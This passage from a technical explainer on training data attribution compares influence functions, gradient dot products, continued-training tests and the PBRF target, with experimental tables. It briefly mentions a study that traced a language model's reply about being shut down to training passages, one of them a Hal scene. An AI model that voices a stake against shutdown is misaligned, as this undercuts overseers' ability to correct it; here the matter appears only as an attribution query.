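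On a logarithmic scale, the distance rose steeply at first and then more slowly along a nearly straight line, so the later growth was roughly exponential. For BERT, straight lines fitted this slower phase well, with an R² of at least 0.9. Their slopes ranged from 30 to 130 per unit of summed learning rate, depending on ε. At the learning rate of 0.00001 originally used to fine-tune BERT, the distance would double every 530 to 2,300 steps.

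The lines for different values of ε had different slopes, whereas a shift proportional to ε would have produced parallel lines. This is more direct evidence that the first-order expansion had stopped working than exponential growth alone, since the shift could grow exponentially and still be proportional to ε.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that it is "incorrect" to test influence functions by retraining from scratch. A test should instead continue training on the perturbed loss for a limited number of steps and report the agreement as a function of the step. Whether there is any effect to predict can depend on the step at which it is measured. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) changed one row of one batch early in the training of small GPT-2 models. Fifty steps later, for all eight random seeds, the models predicted the passage in that row better than models that hadn't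 seen it, but no difference was detectable by the end of training.

### The protocol

Schioppa and colleagues' test has five steps:

1. Choose a checkpoint, 32 training examples and 16 test examples, and compute the attribution score of each of the 512 pairs at that checkpoint.
2. Continue training on the ordinary loss and record the loss on every test example after each step.
3. For each training example x, return to the checkpoint and train again, but subtract 1/100 of the loss on x from the batch loss at every step.
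4. After each step, subtract the test losses of the ordinary run from those of the perturbed run.
5. For each step separately, compute the Pearson correlation between the 512 differences and the 512 scores.

In symbols, the perturbed loss at step t and the agreement R(t) are

perturbed loss = L(batch t) − (1/100) L(x)

R(t) = Pearson correlation, over all pairs (x, z), of score(x, z) and [loss on z in the run perturbed by x − loss on z in the ordinary run]

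Every run uses the same batches in the same order and the same random choices for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Without the perturbation, two runs would therefore be identical, so any difference between them comes from x. This avoids the random variation that hid the leave-one-out effects in Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiment. But the measured effect is specific to one batch order, whereas Wei and colleagues average over many.

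One round of the test takes 33 short runs, one ordinary and 32 perturbed. Each run provides measurements for all 16 test examples at every step, so measuring a whole curve takes no more training than measuring its last point. Schioppa and colleagues repeated the test 9 times for ResNet and 25 times for BERT, with different training and test examples, which gave them a 95% confidence band around each average curve.

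### Reading an agreement curve

An agreement curve plots R(t), the Pearson correlation between the scores and the effects after t steps, against the number of steps. A value near 1 at step 20 means that the effects after 20 steps increase almost linearly with the scores. The scores can still be wrong about which examples help and which harm, because the Pearson correlation ignores a constant offset. Once the confidence band includes zero, the test no longer shows that the scores predict the effects. The height of the peak and the speed of the decline are separate results, since scores can predict the effects well for a few steps or weakly for many.

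Agreement can decline even when the runs aren't diverging exponentially. In the example with one steep and one flat direction, the gradient dot product also matched the effects less well after 100 steps than after 10. The effects there remain exactly proportional to the removed weight at every step, and agreement declines only because the dot product doesn't account for curvature.

Plotting several kinds of score helps identify why accuracy declines. If only the gradient dot product becomes less accurate, its omission of curvature may be the whole explanation. If scores that include curvature also become less accurate, the cause may be a failure of the first-order expansion or a poor estimate of the curvature.

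### The curves for BERT and ResNet

Schioppa and colleagues tested influence functions and single-checkpoint TracIn, which is the gradient dot product. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly fell and fluctuated around zero. For ResNet, the correlation was never high. The gradient dot product soon peaked at about 0.3, and the correlation then faded more slowly than for BERT.

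The decline for BERT followed the same pattern with a later checkpoint. Using three checkpoints for TracIn instead of one lowered the peak slightly. BERT's optimizer, Adam, rescales each parameter's gradient, so Schioppa and colleagues also tried a score that accounts for this, but it predicted worse than the plain one. The decline was slower when they fine-tuned BERT with plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

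They found the same fading in T5, a language model that generates text, and in a Vision Transformer trained on the same images as the ResNet. The Vision Transformer's curve had a high peak, so neither the images nor plain gradient descent can explain the ResNet's low peak. They suspect the ResNet's architecture is the cause. Divergence over many steps isn't a good explanation either, because the agreement would then start near 1 and fall later. The ResNet result therefore supports their theory less strongly than the results for the other three models do.

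The numerical method also made a large difference. People usually compute influence functions with the conjugate gradient method, which assumes all the curvatures are positive. With that method, the correlation fluctuated around zero from the start. Schioppa and colleagues got useful scores only with the conjugate residual method, which allows negative curvatures. Someone using the standard method could easily have concluded that influence functions don't predict even short runs.

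### A perturbation far larger than a deletion

The protocol subtracts 1/100 of an example's loss at every step, much more than is needed to delete the example. Koh and Liang explain that removing one of N examples is the same as lowering its weight by 1/N, which is 0.00002 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. If the batch loss is a mean, as is usual, 1/100 is 500 times as much.

Counting over one pass through the data gives the same answer. With batches of 128, a pass takes 391 steps. Each image appears in only one batch, with a weight of 1/128, but the protocol subtracts 1/100 of the image's loss at every step. Schioppa and colleagues don't state whether their batch loss is a mean or a sum. Even if it is a sum, the subtraction is about four times the size of a deletion.

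Deleting an example reduces its weight to zero. Subtracting 500 times as much makes the weight strongly negative, which trains the model to get the example wrong. Researchers who try to make models forget data call this gradient ascent, and their work suggests how it could affect an agreement curve.

*CE-U* (2025) shows that under gradient ascent, the gradient with respect to the correct label's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. If p falls from 0.99 at the checkpoint to 0.5, this gradient becomes fifty times as large. The attribution score uses only the gradient at the checkpoint, so it misses the increase. The gradient has much less room to grow for a training example the model already gets wrong, so the ranking of examples by effect can change during the run. Such a change lowers the correlation even if the scores would have predicted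 the effect of a true deletion well.

Gradient ascent can also make training unstable. *CE-U*'s formula implies that the push doesn't die away as the model gets the example more wrong, and *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) describes language models breaking down within tens of steps of pure ascent. The ordinary batch loss in Schioppa and colleagues' protocol counteracts this instability. However, in *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) found that weights could still grow excessively when they combined ascent on some data with ordinary training on the rest. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* reports that the ordinary loss can make such a run settle at a stationary point. In the protocol, the ordinary loss has a hundred times the weight of the subtracted one, so a breakdown within a few steps seems unlikely. A gradual change in the size of the pushes is a more plausible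 problem.

A larger perturbation also makes the first-order expansion fail sooner. If the distance between two runs starts out proportional to ε and then doubles at a steady rate, a perturbation 500 times smaller needs about nine more doublings to reach the same distance, so the expansion might stay accurate much longer. But the effects of a large perturbation are easier to measure, since deleting a single example may change a query's loss by less than the rounding error of the computation.

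Wei and colleagues used the same protocol but scaled the subtracted loss by 1/N, which matches the effect of deleting one example from the training loss. They note that Schioppa and colleagues didn't explain why they subtracted the loss at every step, and suggest that doing so makes the result depend less on which batch contains the example. With this smaller perturbation, the agreement of the gradient dot product still declined as training continued. For small networks trained on tabular data, however, the agreement of influence functions computed with two standard methods held steady or improved.

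The size of the perturbation therefore can't be the only reason gradient dot products lose their predictive power. It may explain more of the decline for influence functions, but Wei and colleagues also used smaller models and averaged over 100 batch orders, so the two sets of curves aren't directly comparable. Running the original BERT test with both 1/100 and 1/N, and changing nothing else, would show how much of the decline comes from the size of the perturbation.

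### Correcting a mistake in a few steps

A short run is the natural test for one practical use of attribution scores: correcting a finished model's mistake by training it a little further. Koh and Liang suggested finding the training examples responsible for a mistake, correcting them and retraining the model. Schioppa and colleagues instead train the finished model for at most 50 more steps, with extra weight on 50 influential examples.

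They tried two ways of choosing the examples. One takes the strongest proponents of the wrong prediction, the training examples that support it most according to the scores, and relabels them with the test example's correct label. The other takes the strongest opponents, which push against the wrong prediction, and keeps their labels. For comparison, they also relabelled random training examples from the wrongly predicted class. A correction succeeded if the model's prediction became right within 50 steps. To check for damage, they counted how many of 50 other predictions stayed the same.

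On SST-2, both methods corrected far more mistakes than the random choice did. On CIFAR-10, relabelling the proponents raised the success rate by only 2% on average and cut the number of steps by 6%. Training on opponents did not work there, because only 54% of them had the right label. With two classes, an example that opposes the wrong label usually has the right one, but with ten classes it may have any of the other nine. Schioppa and colleagues note that the weaker result for ResNet also fits its low agreement curve.

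SST-2 and CIFAR-10 contain few labelling errors, so relabelling the proponents usually meant giving correct examples false labels. This can change one prediction, but it's an odd way to repair a model. Schioppa and colleagues therefore also looked at a set of Wikipedia comments with many wrong toxicity labels. The top proponent for one harmless test comment, "Agreed. This is dumb.", was the training comment "Yeah i no it sucks." They collected 14 such pairs, each with a misclassified test comment and a training comment they judged to be mislabelled.

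Correcting the matching training comment fixed the prediction after 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 steps when the training comments were swapped among test comments with the same kind of error. Correcting the matching comments left 98.1% of other predictions unchanged, compared with 96.3% for the swapped ones. The swapped comments were a demanding comparison because all of them had wrong labels and many still had some influence on their new test comment. The researchers picked the 14 pairs themselves, so the experiment shows that the method can work, but not how often a developer would find a mislabelled example behind a mistake.

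## The case for continued training when only the final model is available

Someone who downloads a trained model often gets its parameters but nothing that would let them repeat the training. Wei and colleagues base their case for continued training on this situation, whereas Schioppa and colleagues base theirs on how quickly the scores lose their predictive power. Without the training algorithm, nobody can find out how the model would have turned out if a given example had been left out. But anyone with enough compute can continue training the finished model without that example and see how it changes. Wei and colleagues first posted this argument in December 2024. The version they published at NeurIPS in 2025 adds a comparison with retraining and a test on mislabelled data.

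### Three levels of access

People who have the training algorithm can run it on different subsets of the data and study how the algorithm responds to an example. People who have only checkpoints and details such as the learning rates can trace an example's effect over the course of training, as TracIn does. People who have only the final parameters can study only the final model, though that is also the model that will be used. Wei and colleagues call this setting "final-model-only" and associate it with models from public platforms such as Hugging Face. A developer can be in the same position if rerunning the algorithm is too expensive, as it would be for the 52-billion-parameter model that Grosse and colleagues studied.

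All three levels assume access to the training data, which many developers don't release along with the parameters. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) distinguish more levels of access in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, including those of people who can only query a model and people who don't know its architecture. They also assume that the data are available, partly because attribution has no meaning without a set of candidate examples. They add that laws such as the EU's AI Act push developers towards openness by requiring detailed summaries of training data. But nobody can compute a gradient from a summary or continue training on one, so the final-model-only setting best fits models fine-tuned on a public dataset.

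Zhang and colleagues also note that the linear datamodeling score can't evaluate attribution for one specific checkpoint, such as a downloaded model, because it tests predictions about models retrained on random subsets of the data. When access is missing, they propose training a substitute model on the same data and computing scores from that. The substitute's scores were close to the original's only when both models had the same type of architecture.

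### Sensitivity instead of contribution

Retraining measures an example's contribution, or how much it shaped the model during training. Wei and colleagues note that one "can't go back in time" with only the final model, so they ask about the model's sensitivity to the example, meaning how much its output changes if training continues without that example.

Contribution and sensitivity can differ completely. In the earlier model with examples P and Q, Q contributed to the result of training, but the sensitivity to Q is zero because the model already fits both examples perfectly. A reviewer of the NeurIPS paper raised the same problem, noting that sensitivity may be hard to measure once a model has fully learned an example. Wei and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach. The problem could affect much of the training set in a large network that fits nearly all its data.

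Limited access to a model restricts which questions a person can answer, and the one they need answered may not be among them. Someone who plans to fine-tune a downloaded model may well want to know its sensitivity. But someone who wants to know whether the scene with Hal caused the reply about being shut down is asking about contribution, and measuring sensitivity doesn't answer that question, even when they have no way to retrain.

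### How the measurement works

To measure sensitivity to one training example, Wei and colleagues take these steps:

1. Start from the final parameters, continue training on all the data for a limited time, and record the query's output.
2. Return to the final parameters and do the same without the example, using the same data order.
3. Subtract the first output from the second.
4. Repeat with other random data orders and average the differences.

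In symbols, with f for the query's output,

sensitivity to i = average over data orders of [f(after training without i) − f(after training on all data)]

The subtraction is necessary because people often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Suppose training of the earlier waiting-time model had stopped at a prediction of 4 minutes, although the mean of its examples (2, 4 and 9) is 5. Continued training without the 9-minute example lowers the prediction from 4 to 3, which looks like an effect of −1. But continued training on all three examples would have raised the prediction to 5, so the effect of leaving out the 9-minute example is 3 − 5 = −2.

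Averaging over data orders removes the influence of any one order, which Wei and colleagues regard as a side effect of the training procedure and not a property of the model. Agreement with the scores improved for every method and dataset as they averaged over more orders.

### Spreading the removal over every batch

In step 2, Wei and colleagues keep the example in the training data but subtract 1/n of its loss from the loss of every batch, where n is the number of training examples. Over one pass through the data, the subtracted weights add up to almost exactly the weight that the example has in its own batch.

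Spreading the removal out makes short runs much more informative. On the movie-review sentences of SST-2, one pass takes about 1,000 steps, so a given sentence comes up within the first ten steps in only about one data order in 100. Leaving the sentence out would have no effect after ten steps in the other 99 runs. However, a run with the removal spread out doesn't exactly match a true deletion, because the model trains with a slightly negative weight on the example until its batch arrives.

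### Two ways to subtract the baseline

The definition uses a run on all the data as the baseline. With this baseline, the measured effects on SST-2 and Folktables (a set of census records) all shifted up or down by a common amount that changed during training. Cosine similarity is sensitive to such a shift, so the agreement curves were very noisy.

For their main results, Wei and colleagues therefore subtracted a different baseline, the average output of all the runs that each left out one example. This cancels any shift common to those runs. On the other four datasets, the two baselines gave similar curves.

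The second baseline measures each example's effect relative to the average for the left-out examples. If leaving out any of them raised the query's loss, those that raised it less than average would still appear harmful. This baseline can also make correct scores look inaccurate. Suppose a method correctly predicts that three examples have effects of 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the mean turns the measured effects into −1, 0 and 1, and their cosine similarity with the predictions is only 0.38. This probably didn't distort the main findings much, since Wei and colleagues got similar results with the Spearman correlation, which doesn't change when the same amount is subtracted from every effect.

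### Existing scores as approximations

Wei and colleagues also use continued training to derive the familiar scores. Near the final parameters, they replace the training loss with a simple approximation and add a penalty on distance, which is the damping. They then work out where training would go with and without the example. If the approximation includes only the slope of the loss, the predicted effect is proportional to the gradient dot product. If it also includes the curvature, the result is the damped influence function with an extra term:

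parameter change ≈ ε (H + λI)⁻¹ [∇L(z) + ∇²L(z) Δ]

Here ∇²L(z) is the curvature of the example's own loss, and Δ is the distance the parameters would move if training continued on all the data. If the parameters are already at a minimum of the training loss, Δ is zero and the formula reduces to the usual one.

The waiting-time model shows what the extra term does. When the model predicts 4 minutes, the 4-minute example has no gradient, so the usual influence function predicts that removing it has no effect. With further training, the model's prediction settles at 5 with the example and 5.5 without it, so the true effect of removal is +0.5. The extra term raises the undamped estimate of this effect from 0 to +0.33. Koh and Liang left the term out because it is small near a minimum. Wei and colleagues left it out of their experiments for consistency with existing methods, but suggest that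 including it could improve scores.

Because this derivation doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum, they argue that gradient-based scores suit questions about sensitivity better than questions about retraining. The derivation does assume that the parameters move only a little.

### The experiments

Wei and colleagues trained a small multilayer perceptron on each of four tabular datasets. Two are for regression, predicting the strength of concrete and the energy efficiency of buildings. The other two are for classification. FICO contains credit data, and in Folktables the model predicts whether a person in Massachusetts earns more than $50,000. They also trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned BERT on SST-2.

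They picked the left-out examples at random, 100 for each tabular dataset and 50 each for CIFAR-10 and SST-2. This avoids a weakness of earlier tests that checked only the highest-scoring examples. They averaged over 100 random seeds, each giving a different data order. They then compared scores with effects for 100 test examples, or for the whole test set on the two regression problems.

The table shows training length in epochs (passes through the data). The last column compares epochs times learning rate with the same product for the original training, assuming each learning rate stayed constant.

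| Data | Original epochs | Original rate | Further epochs | Further rate | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, Energy | 1,000 | 0.3 | 500 | 0.03 | 5% |
| FICO | 1,000 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.0001 | 2% |
| Folktables | 100 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.0001 | 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.04 | 2% |
| SST-2 | 19 | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.5% |

By this measure all the runs were short, even the 500 epochs on the regression data.

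### Results for the different methods

On most datasets, the gradient dot product was among the best methods at first but became less accurate as training continued. On the tabular data, the highest cosine similarities were around 0.8 or above. Wei and colleagues suggest that the decline may be faster when the final model is further from a minimum, because the parameters then move more. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients generally made it less accurate, except on CIFAR-10.

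Wei and colleagues computed influence functions with conjugate gradients and with LiSSA, another iterative method for handling the inverse curvature matrix. The agreement of these influence functions stayed level or rose during the run, and on Folktables the conjugate gradient version eventually overtook the declining dot product. But no influence function reached the peak of the best gradient product on any dataset. This is surprising because researchers who test scores against retraining usually find influence functions stronger.

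Damping may explain part of this gap. By the rough rule from the first section, Wei and colleagues' damping of 0.01 corresponds to about 2,500 steps at their learning rate for CIFAR-10, but they stopped after about 1,000. They didn't tune the damping further, although with a large enough value, influence functions should at least match the dot product's early peak. The comparison therefore doesn't show that influence functions are worse in general.

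DataInf, a kind of influence function that takes less compute, behaved almost exactly like the gradient dot product, with a cosine similarity usually above 0.95. Its formula is a weighted gradient dot product for each layer minus a correction for curvature, and the correction seems to have been small in these experiments.

EK-FAC did worse than LiSSA on three of the tabular datasets and about as well or better on Folktables, CIFAR-10 and SST-2. TRAK did poorly on every dataset. It had the best linear datamodeling scores in most of Park and colleagues' comparisons, but those scores came from versions that combine several trained models, which someone with only the final model can't use.

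### Images and text

Agreement was much lower for the larger models, with similarities of at most about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on SST-2. Wei and colleagues concede that the scores may not match continued training at all on these two datasets.

The immediate reason is that a few examples dominated the measured effects. For SST-2, nearly all of the 50 left-out examples had effects close to zero. For almost every test sentence, the largest effects came from the same two fragments, the negative "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and the positive "a fresh infusion". Wei and colleagues infer that these two mattered to BERT's judgment of sentiment in general. The SST-2 result therefore depends heavily on whether a method picks out these two fragments.

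A method can give both fragments the correct sign and still get a low cosine similarity. Suppose the two fragments have effects of +1 and −1 and the other 48 examples have none. If the method gives all 50 examples scores of equal size, its cosine similarity is only 0.2. The low numbers for SST-2 could therefore come from scores that contain some useful information, though anyone who relied on them would waste time on many irrelevant examples.

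### The comparison with retraining

For the concrete and energy data, Wei and colleagues also retrained the networks from scratch, leaving out each example in turn. The gradient-based scores were nearly uncorrelated with the effects of retraining, though some of them agreed well with continued training. This looks like direct evidence that the scores predict sensitivity rather than contribution.

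However, their description of this comparison doesn't mention averaging over random seeds, which they did for continued training. Without averaging, random variation of the kind that Karthikeyan and Søgaard found could have made even a perfect score for contribution appear to fail. The experiment therefore can't show whether the result reflects a difference between the two questions or noise in one of the measurements. Averaging the retrained outputs over 100 seeds would help and should be feasible for networks this small.

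### Finding mislabelled examples

To check that continued training measures something useful, Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% of the left-out examples in the three datasets with two classes, then tested whether the measured sensitivities could identify the flipped examples. They scored this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. After one epoch, the AUC was 0.76 for FICO, 0.63 for Folktables and 0.995 for SST-2.

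These results show that the measured effects contain information about labelling errors, but they are weaker evidence that finding the errors requires continued training. Wei and colleagues don't mention training the final model on the flipped labels first, and the compute they report for SST-2 covers only the continued training. If the model had learned the correct labels, it would disagree with most of the flipped ones. It classified 92.9% of the SST-2 validation sentences correctly, so listing the training examples with the highest loss might have found the errors almost as well. Comparing the two methods would show what continued training adds.

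### Why short runs can be expensive

One epoch of continued training for BERT took about 12 minutes on one graphics processor, including frequent evaluation on the test examples. The total is

50 examples × 100 seeds × 12 minutes = 60,000 minutes = 1,000 GPU-hours

BERT's original fine-tuning lasted 19 epochs, so the 1,000 GPU-hours would be enough to fine-tune it about 260 times. Computing a linear datamodeling score with 500 runs on half the data, as Park and colleagues did, would take about 950 GPU-hours at the same speed. It would also test the scores of the whole training set together, while continued training measures the effects of only 50 sentences in its 1,000 GPU-hours. When the original training is short, continued training may not save any computation.

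Continued training saves much more compute when the original training was long. For a model that took a million steps to train, 5,000 runs of 1,000 steps each use about as much compute as training the model five times, while the linear datamodeling score uses as much as training it 250 times.

Wei and colleagues found that the first 10 or 20 seeds brought most of the benefit of averaging. Using that many would reduce the computation for BERT from 1,000 GPU-hours to between 100 and 200. Even with ten seeds, measuring the effect of each of the more than 60,000 sentences in SST-2 would take at least 120,000 GPU-hours. Continued training can therefore check attribution scores for a sample of sentences but can't replace the scores. Wei and colleagues also suggest LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. This would take even less computation, but it would measure the effect of a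 different kind of training.

### Choosing the optimizer, learning rate and stopping point

Continuing training requires choosing an optimizer and a learning rate. In their main experiments, Wei and colleagues used the original optimizer and a learning rate at least ten times smaller than the original, because the model was already closer to a minimum. Someone who has only the final parameters may not know the original optimizer or learning rate, so two people could choose different settings and measure different sensitivities for the same model.

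On the tabular data, Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with Adam instead of plain gradient descent. The results were broadly similar, with two exceptions. On Folktables, the gradient products peaked after a few epochs rather than at the start. On the regression data, the influence functions peaked and then declined, so the finding that they hold up over longer runs depends partly on the optimizer.

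The delayed peak may come from Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. If only the final parameters are available, Adam must start with no history, so its first step is about the same size for nearly every parameter, however large the gradient. Removing a tiny part of the loss then hardly changes that step.

Wei and colleagues changed the learning rate only together with the optimizer, so the effect of the learning rate alone remains untested. With plain gradient descent and small steps, doubling the learning rate should have much the same effect as doubling the number of steps, so the number of epochs means little without the learning rate.

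Wei and colleagues leave open how long continued training should run. The run has to be long enough to produce a measurable effect but short enough that the result still describes the original model. They suggest that the range over which gradient-based approximations stay accurate could help set the length. Using that range in a test of those same approximations would be risky, because it selects the run length at which they do best.

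The choice can matter even for a very simple model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence ranking depends on the output measured, the change made to the data and the training that follows. They tested this with logistic regression on images of clothing, where the loss has a single minimum and random starting points don't matter. The ranking of training examples after one step was close to the ranking after five, but nearly uncorrelated with the ranking obtained by letting the model settle at its new minimum after a very small change in an example's weight. As with examples A and B in the first section, the length of training alone changed which examples mattered most. A model's measured sensitivity to an example therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the training that produced it.

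## The case for a target built to match influence functions

A low correlation between scores and measured effects can mean that the scores are inaccurate, or that they accurately estimate something the test didn't measure. Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that the second explanation accounts for most of the failures of influence functions in neural networks, because retraining and ordinary continued training measure a different effect from the one the scores estimate. They defined that effect with a separate training objective, whose solution is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

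Part of their motive was practical. Someone who finds a faster way to invert the curvature matrix may want to know whether the new scores are as accurate as the old ones. Retraining is little help, because the scores may match the retraining results poorly even if the inversion is perfect. Searching for mislabelled data is only an indirect test. Li and colleagues later argued more generally that researchers should compare a score with a reference that involves the same output, the same change to the data and the same kind of training before treating disagreement as an error in the score.

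### Five sources of mismatch

Bae and colleagues divide the gap between leave-one-out retraining and influence functions into five parts. The first arises because retraining begins at random parameters (a cold start), while an influence function describes a change close to the finished parameters (a warm start). When the loss has many minima, the two starts can lead to different models, as in the example with P and Q.

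The next part comes from damping, which acts like a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the finished parameters. Ordinary continued training has no such penalty.

Unfinished training adds a third difference, because more training changes the model even with all the data present. Bae and colleagues call this change a nuisance for anyone who wants to know what one example did, and consider influence functions arguably more useful than retraining in this respect.

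The fourth part is linearization. The model's response to a change in an example's weight is generally nonlinear, but the influence function approximates it with a straight line. The last part is solver error, which arises because nobody can invert the curvature matrix of a large network exactly. Stopping LiSSA early, for example, effectively adds extra damping.

Bae and colleagues call the effects of the starting point, damping and unfinished training "gaps" because they are differences between the answers to different questions, and would remain even if the calculation were perfect. They call linearization and the solver's inaccuracy "errors", which a better calculation could reduce.

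### The objective and its three terms

Write θₛ for the finished parameters, h(θ, xᵢ) for the network's output on training input xᵢ, and z for the example to be removed. The PBRF is the set of parameters θ that minimizes

(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θₛ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

With ε = 1/N, this represents the removal of one example out of N.

The first term penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the training data. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which compares a new output y with the finished model's output yₛ:

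Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yₛ) − ∇Lᵢ(yₛ) · (y − yₛ)

This term is the height of the loss above its tangent at the old output. It is zero if the output hasn't changed, and never negative for the usual losses, which are convex in the output. For half the squared error, it equals half the squared change in the prediction and does not depend on the true label. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, minimizing this term amounts to training on the same inputs with the finished model's predicted probabilities as the labels.

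The second term subtracts the loss on z, which pushes the model to fit z less well. The third is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters close to where they were.

When ε = 1/N, the loss on z in the first term cancels with the loss on z in the second, which has the opposite sign. This leaves a push of constant strength on the model's output for z. The objective therefore avoids the growing push that can arise when continued training subtracts much more of an example's loss than deleting the example would.

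### Removing the effect of longer training

If ε is zero, the finished model already minimizes the whole objective, since its predictions and parameters haven't changed. Further training can't lower this objective, however early the original training stopped. Any shift in the minimum must therefore come from removing z.

In the waiting-time model with examples of 2, 4 and 9 minutes, suppose again that training stopped at a prediction of 4. With no example removed, ordinary training would raise the prediction to 5, but the PBRF objective without damping keeps it at 4. Removing the 9-minute example under this objective lowers the prediction to 1.5, an effect of −2.5, whereas the influence function at the same point predicts an effect of −1.67. The difference is linearization error, which is large here only because there are three examples.

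The link to influence functions is exact when the network's outputs are approximated as linear functions of the parameters, the loss as a quadratic function of the outputs, and the loss on z as linear. The solution is then the damped influence function with the Gauss–Newton matrix G in place of H. G includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs but leaves out the curvature of the network itself.

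For the usual losses, G has no negative curvature, so in principle any positive damping makes it safe to invert. The strongly negative curvature that Schioppa and colleagues found in their ResNet therefore isn't an obstacle for this target. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) proves that G is the exact curvature of the objective's first term at the finished model. G is thus the correct matrix for the PBRF, although people often describe it as a convenient approximation to H.

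### Measuring the five parts

For each network, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. They retrained from scratch for one and a half times the original number of epochs, using the original initialization and keeping the original batch order for the original number of epochs. They also trained from the finished parameters for half the original number of epochs. Some of these runs used the ordinary loss without the removed example, some added the damping penalty, and some used the PBRF objective or its linearized version.

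This gave a chain of models from full retraining to the influence function, each differing from the next in one way. The table shows the average distance between the outputs of neighbouring models on the training data. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, and the Transformer is a small language model with two layers. FashionMNIST is a set of clothing images, and Penn Treebank is a collection of English text.

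| Model and data | Starting point | Damping | Unfinished training | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

For the neural networks, the gaps are much larger than the errors. Even for the Transformer, the least favourable case, the linearization error is about a sixth the size of the damping gap.

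The small errors are weaker evidence than they look. Removing one example barely changes the PBRF objective, so the PBRF solution and the influence function's estimate both stay close to the finished model. The two can therefore be close to each other even if the estimate gets the direction of the change wrong. Correlations are more informative because they compare the changes themselves.

### Correlations on MNIST

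Bae and colleagues measured changes in test loss in three ways and compared each with the changes that influence functions predicted. They trained all the networks in this comparison on a tenth of MNIST. The first three columns give Pearson correlations, and the last gives the Spearman correlation for the PBRF.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF | PBRF (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
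| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The influence functions agreed well with the PBRF for every network, but not consistently with either kind of ordinary training. Each correlation rests on only 20 removals. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.22 from 20 pairs has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.60, so it could reflect no agreement or moderate agreement. The interval is much narrower for 0.98 (0.95 to 0.99), and for ResNet-20's 0.81 it is 0.57 to 0.92. The contrast with the PBRF is therefore much more certain than the exact values of the other correlations.

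A few extreme values probably account for the −0.55 for the MLP. The Spearman correlation for the same comparison was 0.01, so influence functions didn't rank the examples backwards. An appendix table that seems to cover the same experiment has −0.10 instead. For LeNet, the Pearson correlation with the PBRF is 0.93 but the Spearman correlation is only 0.52, which suggests that the scores identified the largest effects but often put the smaller ones in the wrong order.

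Much of the disagreement with continued training came from the longer training itself. Bae and colleagues also tried the correction that Wei and colleagues later developed, which subtracts a run on all the data from the run without the example. In a version of the MNIST test that used H instead of G, this raised the MLP's Pearson correlation from 0.21 to 0.73, while the PBRF reached 0.98. On the energy data, it raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.92, close to the PBRF's 0.95. Wei and colleagues point out that Bae and colleagues didn't average these runs over random trainings, so averaging might improve the results further.

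Bae and colleagues also varied the MLP's settings. Wider networks had a smaller linearization error, which fits earlier findings that wide networks behave more like linear models. Depth made no clear difference, although Basu and colleagues had found that it mattered. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearization error, so the good results for single examples may not carry over to large groups.

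### Checking scores for language models

Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF to check whether EK-FAC was as accurate as LiSSA. EK-FAC is the approximation they used to search for passages that influenced the reply about being shut down. LiSSA takes far more computation because it has to run again for every query.

Their small-scale tests were larger than those of Bae and colleagues. They used multilayer perceptrons for the concrete, energy, MNIST and FashionMNIST data, and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. For each of ten test examples per dataset, they computed the Pearson correlation between the scores of 500 random training examples and the PBRF. They then averaged the ten correlations for each dataset. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA on every dataset, and both beat the gradient dot product.

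Grosse and colleagues then repeated the test on a language model with 810 million parameters, using five queries, including the one about being shut down. The methods ranked in the same order. But the PBRF is hard to compute at this size. The researchers couldn't be confident of minimizing the objective accurately, so they approximated the solution with many training steps. Part of any disagreement between a method's estimates and the computed PBRF could therefore come from error in this approximation.

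They did not run the PBRF test on the 52-billion-parameter model, for which the scene with Hal ranked first. For that model, they also simplified EK-FAC further by splitting each of its matrices into two blocks to save memory. On the 810-million-parameter model, the simplified scores still correlated well with the full ones. The PBRF test therefore supports the method on a model whose top passages merely shared words with the reply, and the Hal result depends on the method working equally well on the larger model.

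Grosse and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they want to understand. They expect influence functions to miss changes that require many parts of a network to develop together, such as the formation of complex circuits or a global rearrangement of what the network has learned.

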